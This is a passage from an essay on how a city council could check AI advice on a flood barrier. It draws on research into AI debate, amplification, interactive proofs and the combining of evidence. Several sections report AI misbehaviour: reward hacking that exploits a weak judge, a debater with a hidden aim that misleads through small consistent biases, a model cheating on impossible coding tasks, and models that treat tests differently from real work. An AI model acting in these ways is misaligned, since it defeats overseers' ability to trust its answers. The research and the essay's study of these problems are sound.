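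These debates were very short, and longer ones might have done better. In the main experiment, people who read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. A council that has already read the recommendation to build may likewise become more confident in it after a debate, even if it is wrong, so at least some of the judges, like the engineers who scored the report, should not know which side the original AI took.

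### AI judges and debate as training

Using AI judges would let the council run hundreds of debates cheaply, but the evidence for them is weaker. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debates could mislead them more easily than inform them.

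Panels of AI judges had a further weakness. When the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had them discuss a debate, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges who started with the true belief abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who started with the false belief switched to the true one. In panels of different models, minority judges who started with the false belief were more likely to switch than those who started with the true one.

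*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its points without checking them.

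Elasky and colleagues found that one round of criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. For the council, this suggests a shorter procedure in which a second AI writes one critique and an engineer investigates each point in it. However, the study tested only problems whose answers a computer can check, and it leaves open whether the result extends to fuzzy tasks.

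Debate was originally meant for training AIs, and other researchers have tested whether using it this way prevents reward hacking, in which an AI learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without one and 77% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers. More usefully, accuracy with a critic then stayed close to its peak. This matters because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

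The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although they acknowledge that a short limit can also keep a good critic from explaining itself. The council could set a similar limit for both sides.

### Questions without a correct side

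All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues chose them because a change of mind doesn't show that anyone's judgement has improved when the question has no known answer. The barrier decision differs from the questions in these experiments in ways that affect how a debate should work.

The fact that would settle a debate may not exist yet. If the AIs disagree about how many homes flooded in a past storm, the judge can check the damage survey. If they disagree about how often the gates will close in 2060, the judge can only examine the assumptions behind the two forecasts. This is still worth doing, since one of the AIs may have used the wrong gate height. But the AIs could agree on every fact that can be checked and still disagree about the forecast, leaving the judge with nothing more to look up.

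Both sides may also be partly right. In the original proposal, a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. That makes sense for a mathematical proof, but the best cases for building and for waiting will probably each contain a weak point. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. If the first AI gives a 60% chance that the port will lose less than a tenth of its trade, the second can't refute this by describing one way the port might lose more. The researchers warn that this needs testing, because people find such arguments hard to judge. They also acknowledge reasonable doubts about whether debate works for complex moral questions, and the choice between protecting homes and protecting the port's trade is partly a moral one.

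In the experiments with people, each AI also had to argue for an assigned side. The council doesn't have to assign sides. In the original proposal, both AIs may give the same answer, and either may argue that nobody can know the answer yet, as long as it can justify this. If both AIs chose to argue for a two-year survey of the harbour bed before any decision, the council would learn more than if it had forced one to argue for building and the other for waiting. It would learn less from their agreement if they were copies of one model.

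### Rejecting a bad argument for the wrong reason

Judges can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason, just as reviewers can accept a recommendation for a different reason than the adviser's. Suppose the AI's case for building the barrier counts flood damage that the barrier couldn't have prevented. The council rejects the case, but only because the opposing AI claimed that the clay under the gates is 40 metres deep. If a survey then finds 15 metres of clay, the council may accept the case even though it still counts that damage.

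In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies record only whether the judge's verdict was right. They collected long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the invented language Lojban, and experts marked the errors. An AI that examines one of these answers has to say whether it contains a flaw and, if so, identify it. In some programming examples, an argument correctly rejects a piece of code but blames the wrong part, and the AI has to notice this error.

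Such a test needs experts who already know where the errors are. Even without them, the council can ask each judge to name the one point that decided the verdict, then send those points to people who can investigate them. If seven of nine councillors reject the case for building because of the clay, the city should drill boreholes before treating the matter as settled.

### True statements that mislead

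A debate can leave judges with a false impression even if every statement is true and the verdict is right. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters mislead judges with claims that were each correct but misleading together. The opponent had to challenge one particular claim, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims support together, so that the opponent could dispute the overall impression.

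*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a version of the problem that this remedy may miss, because it concerns something the judge was never asked about. Suppose the council asks only whether the barrier will cost more than 5 billion euros. The AI answers correctly but takes all of its examples from cities that suffered terrible floods, so the councillors come away keener to build.

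In one mathematical model of debate, a debater gives a series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are too far from the truth, but small deviations are safe. If the debater consistently leans the same way, the record of the debate can reveal more and more about a separate matter while the debater remains likely to win. For small deviations, this information grows with the square of their size and in proportion to the number of rounds. A longer debate can therefore give a debater with a hidden aim more room to pursue it.

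Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy: examining several rounds together. Suppose the AI makes twelve estimates of flood damage, each about 3% above the engineers' figure. No single estimate looks suspicious, but if errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all twelve would be too high only once in 4,096 times. The check requires a trusted figure for comparison, and the engineers' own figures could be too low. The model also measures only how much information the record contains, not how far real judges would be misled.

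### Questioning one AI with random checks

A council with only one AI could question it using a method that has a mathematical guarantee. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) borrows the idea from computer science, where a weak verifier can test a much more powerful program by asking it questions it can't prepare for. A person keeps choosing details to check, and accepts the AI's claim once enough checks have passed.

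Their guarantee has three main conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false. There must also be a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check, however cleverly the AI answers, and another on how often the person makes mistakes. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no clashes. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the problem.

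More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a careless checker more chances to reject a true one. Suppose a council is checking whether the 1,000 figures in an AI's report match their sources, and considers 100 mismatches unacceptable. If a clerk never misses a mismatch, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if the clerk wrongly flags 1% of correct figures, a perfect report would pass all 29 checks only 75% of the time. Detecting ten mismatches with the same reliability would take 299 checks, and a perfect report would then pass only 5% of the time. A second person should therefore confirm any mismatch before the council rejects the report.

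This works for the figures in the report because the council can list them all and pick some at random. It has no such list for the claim that building now is better than waiting, and it doesn't know how likely a given question is to expose a mistake in that claim. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value. They also tested the procedure only in simulations, with an AI playing the person. The answers this AI accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

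### How to test debate on undecided questions

Researchers can't score a debate about the barrier by whether the judges chose correctly, but they could still learn a good deal by having many panels judge separate debates about the same real, undecided question.

Experiments can measure how much the result depends on the debaters' skill. Suppose half of the panels hear a strong model argue for building and a weaker model argue for waiting, and the other half hear the same models with their sides swapped. If 70% of panels choose to build when the strong model argues for it, and 45% when the weaker model does, swapping the debaters has changed the share choosing to build by 25 percentage points. A council that held only one debate could not detect this effect.

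The researchers could also plant errors in the documents both AIs use, such as flood damage counted in the wrong years, and record how often the debate exposed each error and how often the judges gave it as their reason. As another partial measure, each judge could estimate the chance that the lowest bid will exceed 2 billion euros, both before and after the debate, and the researchers could score these forecasts when the bids arrive. To detect side effects, they could ask the judges about matters the debate didn't cover, such as whether the city should spend more on flood defences in general.

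Some panels should serve as comparison groups that don't watch a debate. Some of these should see only the AI's recommendation, some should question an AI that chose its own side, and some should read the recommendation with a single critique. If the panels that read a critique find as many planted errors and forecast the bids as well as those that watch a full debate, the council can use the critique instead of the longer procedure.

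The judges' values are the hardest part to assess. The researchers could ask each judge, before and after the debate, how many days of port closure they would accept each year to protect a thousand homes. A judge who goes from five days to twenty may have learned that a closure costs the port less than they had thought, which would be a good reason to change their answer. If answers change just as much among judges who were told the cost of a closure at the start, the debate has probably changed how they weigh homes against trade, and the researchers would have to find out which arguments did so.

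## Dividing a judgement into parts and adding up the evidence

In a debate, the two AIs choose which part of the question the judges look at. The council could instead divide the whole question itself, give each part to someone able to check it, and combine the answers. For example, a clerk can check how often high water passed a certain mark last year, even though nobody can check "build now instead of waiting" as a whole. Researchers developed this idea, like debate, mainly for training AI systems.

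### Splitting a question that is too hard to check

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to several copies of an AI and combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer in one step. The improved AI helps the person with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At first the AI's answers are useless, and it learns only what the person could answer alone. If each round adds a little, the AI may eventually answer about as well as an enormous team of people would, even though nobody gave it the correct answer to a hard question.

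The method worked on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real questions well.

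Christiano and colleagues sketch how this method might work for a city that has to choose between two transit systems and would wait ten years to see the results. They split the choice into usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost further, down to finding comparable projects and estimating how the new one differs. A person still has to decide how much usefulness justifies how much cost. Christiano and colleagues hope the AI would learn such value judgements from how that person combines the answers.

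*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, from the same year, proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits up the grading of an AI's work. If an AI writes a novel, other AIs can summarise the plot and follow each character's development, so that a person can grade the novel without reading all of it. These helpers have easier jobs, and people have already trained them in the same way. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an early practical use of splitting, in which a model summarised short passages of a book and then summarised those summaries.

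The list of parts has to be complete, because training may push the AI in any direction on an aspect of the work that nobody grades. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one AI propose the list and another look for omissions. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes by helper AIs grow into larger ones in the judgements that rely on them.

### The parts of the barrier advice

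The council could split the AI's recommendation like this:

| Part of the question | What someone can check now | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How high does the water get today? | Tide gauge records | Almost nothing |
| How far will the sea rise by 2060? | Whether the AI used published estimates correctly | Which estimates to believe |
| At what tide will the gates close? | The design documents | Whether later operators will keep to that level |
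| What will the barrier cost? | Final costs of past projects | Which projects are comparable |
| How much damage would floods do if the city waited? | Damage surveys and property records | How many people will live there by then |
| What would the city learn by waiting? | Which studies are under way | Whether their results would change the design |
| How do homes compare with the port's trade? | What each closure costs the port | How much each should count |

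Different people can check different rows, and a specialist may be useful even without knowing the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy when no single expert can supply the right answers. In a simple case, the AI picks one of four causes for each of many quay failures. A corrosion specialist may not know why a quay failed but can say that corrosion wasn't the cause. Suppose that for each failure, specialists rule out one of the three wrong causes at random, and the AI had chosen that cause 10% of the time. This catches only a third of the AI's mistakes, so the AI must be wrong about 30% of the time. The council could use this method to grade the AI on quays, where there are many cases, but not on the barrier.

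### When splitting helps

Splitting a question into parts improves accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into about nine parts each. The model answered the parts, passed the ones it was unsure about to people, and then combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each figure may depend on a handful of answers, and the participants were not experts.

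Splitting the judgement into parts made no difference when the question was whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. This was because the model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so nobody looked into it. The council could make the same mistake if it was mainly worried that the AI favours large projects but drew up a table of seven sensible questions about tides, costs and trade.

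People also need to do some of the work themselves. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, such as factual claims and records of AI behaviour. With a similar splitting method, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36% to 22% on the items that the AI model Gemini got wrong when it worked alone. On one of the datasets, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it shows how overseers can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. The council's engineers should therefore write down their own answer to each part before they see the AI's.

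### Parts that stay fuzzy

The council will not be able to check some parts, however finely it divides the question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for the UK AI Security Institute in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making more capable AI systems safe. The research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

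Like the risk report that METR reviewed, that assessment is a one-off judgement. Testing it by releasing the model is dangerous, because the result could be catastrophic if the assessment was wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, describes this trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but the patients may die. A city that waits to see whether it floods faces a similar trade-off.

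Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy for people to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and consulting more physicists would not have corrected the error. They were able to correct it through Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's better theory in 1905. A developer with a new model, or a council with one harbour, may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

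Splitting a fuzzy question usually leaves some fuzzy parts. In a safety assessment, for example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one. For the barrier, a similar question is how much six foreign barriers reveal about this harbour. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

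They also expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. And AI systems can produce far more work than people have time to read, and some of that work may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

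This is partly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite many examples of bad behaviour in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The council may be in a worse position than a developer in one respect, because reading AI research reports isn't its members' job.

### Trusting an adviser beyond what people can check

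The main alternative is to train an AI on tasks that people can grade, then rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. This applies the transfer assumption to training as well as testing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI will learn to predict bad measurements. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they have some way to grade the harder task.

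Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and how carefully other physicists reviewed the book. Most people do some of both. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few suspects could invent such a story. A highly capable AI could invent one easily, so the same detail from it would be much weaker evidence.

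People can evaluate the process by measuring how well skill carries over between tasks they can grade. Suppose they can grade problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train the AI on level one and test it on level two, and a good result is some evidence about level three. Similarly, if an AI's developers had adapted it using records of quay repairs, the council could test it on harbour tunnels. But the step from tunnels to a barrier may be larger than the step from quays to tunnels. The test also fails, as seed questions do, if the AI treats tests differently from real work.

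Carlsmith doubts that splitting a judgement into parts can make up for a large gap in knowledge. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if each received a small piece. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, and thinks AI systems could do much of this research to improve the methods for judging everything else.

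*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is more optimistic still, though it concedes that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Leike argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, and can have AI systems try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Leike also argues that researchers don't need to oversee a superhuman AI directly if they have a trustworthy AI that is about as good at research as they are, since they can still read its work and it can help with the rest. *takes on automating alignment* cites an Anthropic experiment in which AI models did better than human researchers on an alignment task with a clear score, although its author thinks people could have won if they had run as many experiments.

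In a comment on Leike's post, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, objected that research is full of small fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate and check them. Closely related AI models may also make the same misjudgements. Leike replied that most of these judgements matter little and that people would still review the important results. For the barrier, that reply is convincing on soil samples and wave-tank tests, which engineers can repeat, but less convincing on whether to build now or wait, because the council has no experiment to repeat.

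### Adding up the evidence

After checking the parts, the council has to combine the results, and it can make a serious mistake here even if every result is correct. Suppose five checks each favour the advice by three to one, meaning that each result is three times as likely if building now is right as if it is wrong. If the checks are independent, the ratios multiply to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and a council that began with even odds should now be 99.6% sure. But if all five checks rest on a single source, such as one sea-level forecast, they count as one check, so the odds are three to one and the council should be only 75% sure.

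Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a sound check has a 75% chance of favouring the advice if it is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that there is a chance c of a shared flaw that makes every check favour the advice whether it is right or not. If n checks all favour the advice, the likelihood ratio is

(c + (1 − c) × 0.75ⁿ) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.25ⁿ).

Starting from even odds, the council should then be this confident in the advice:

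| Favourable checks | No shared flaw | 1% chance of one | 10% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% | 76% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 60% |

A 10% chance of a shared flaw removes nearly all the benefit of having five checks instead of one. Ten favourable checks are even weaker evidence than three. Ten sound checks, each with a 75% chance of favouring correct advice, would all favour it only about 6% of the time, so perfect agreement starts to suggest that the checks share the flaw.

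The council has no record of past barrier advice to calculate these ratios from, so it has to estimate them. Some checks deserve much less than three to one. Passing a consistency test, for example, might count for only 1.2 to 1. The council can repeat the calculation with high and low estimates to see how much the total changes.

### Finding what the checks share

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors in safety research to three places. AI systems have training data and methods in common, human reviewers have biases in common, and separate studies may start from the same assumptions. The council can look for all of these by listing what each check relies on:

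| Check | City's sea-level forecast | City's damage survey | AI models | City's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison with past projects | No | No | Yes | No |
| Consistency tests | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineers' scores | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debate between two AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advice from a second AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of these five checks use the same sea-level forecast. The council can test how much that matters by halving the forecast rise and rerunning those four. If the engineers and the second AI then prefer waiting, their earlier support came mostly from the forecast, and the council should count it only once.

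Comparing the checks two at a time can miss a connection among three or more. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one landed and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Evidence can have similar hidden links, which is one reason Bowkis and colleagues point to methods from safety engineering. Engineers sometimes draw a diagram called a Bayesian belief network, which shows how the pieces of evidence depend on each other and lets a computer combine them.

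The council can also choose new checks that are likely to fail for different reasons. Human panels are a good candidate. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of unaided panels had a correlation of 0.41 with those of AI models, while the errors of two AI models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60. The panels were right and the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone.

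The researchers found no reliable rule for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. They tried many, mostly based on how confident each was, but on average even the best did slightly worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. So if an engineer and the AI disagree about flood damage, the council should find out why instead of siding with whichever sounds more certain.

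### Accepting the advice, checking further or taking a smaller step

The combined figure is useful only if it helps the council decide what to do next. Suppose the council settles on 75%. If building now is right, the city will be €1 billion better off than if it waits, and if building now is wrong, it will be €2 billion worse off (again, these figures are invented). Signing the construction contract today is then worth

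0.75 × €1 billion − 0.25 × €2 billion = €250 million

more than waiting, on average. The council should sign rather than wait as long as its confidence is above two-thirds, where the expected gain is zero.

It could also pay an outside institute €40 million for a one-year study that uses its own model of the sea and its own survey of the harbour. Suppose the study has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, whichever answer that is. In 100 such situations, building now would be right in 75, and the study would favour building in 60 of those and in 5 of the other 25. After a favourable study, the council would be 92% sure (60 out of 65) and would build. After an unfavourable one, it would be 43% sure (15 out of 35) and would wait. Following the study is therefore worth

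0.60 × €1 billion − 0.05 × €2 billion = €500 million

on average before its costs, twice as much as signing today.

The study also takes time. If the city goes on to build, a year's delay adds €100 million in flood risk and higher prices. The chance that it builds is 65%, so the expected cost of the delay is €65 million.

The council could avoid the delay by paying only for the design now and leaving the construction contract unsigned until the study is finished, since engineers would spend the first year designing the barrier anyway. The design costs €80 million. The city would have to spend that money if it builds, but would lose it if it waits. With a 35% chance of waiting, the expected loss is €28 million.

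| Choice | Expected gain compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| Sign the construction contract now | €250 million |
| Do the study, then decide | €395 million |
| Do the study and the design together, then decide | €432 million |

A council that treated its five checks as independent would have started at 99.6%. An unfavourable study would have lowered that only to about 98%, so the council would have built anyway and had no reason to pay for the study. By counting the same evidence five times, it would have given up about €180 million in expected value.

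Further checking is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. If the study had a 60% chance of being right instead of 80%, an unfavourable result would leave the council exactly two-thirds sure. Building and waiting would then be equally good, so the study would be worth nothing. A study that used the city's sea-level forecast could be nearly as useless, however thorough it looked, because it would probably repeat the forecast's mistakes.

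The gain and loss in this calculation include a judgement about homes and trade, which the councillors have to make themselves. They can still test whether the choice depends on that judgement. If a mistaken decision to build would cost €3 billion instead of €2 billion, signing today would be worth no more than waiting, but doing the study and the design together would still be worth about €380 million.

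A formally reversible step may still be hard to reverse, since officials who have spent €80 million on a design will probably want to use it. As with the limit on bids, the council should announce beforehand which result would make it wait. In the first year, it should also take only steps it can undo. It could buy the old customs house now and sell it if it decides to wait, but it shouldn't demolish the building until it has read the study.
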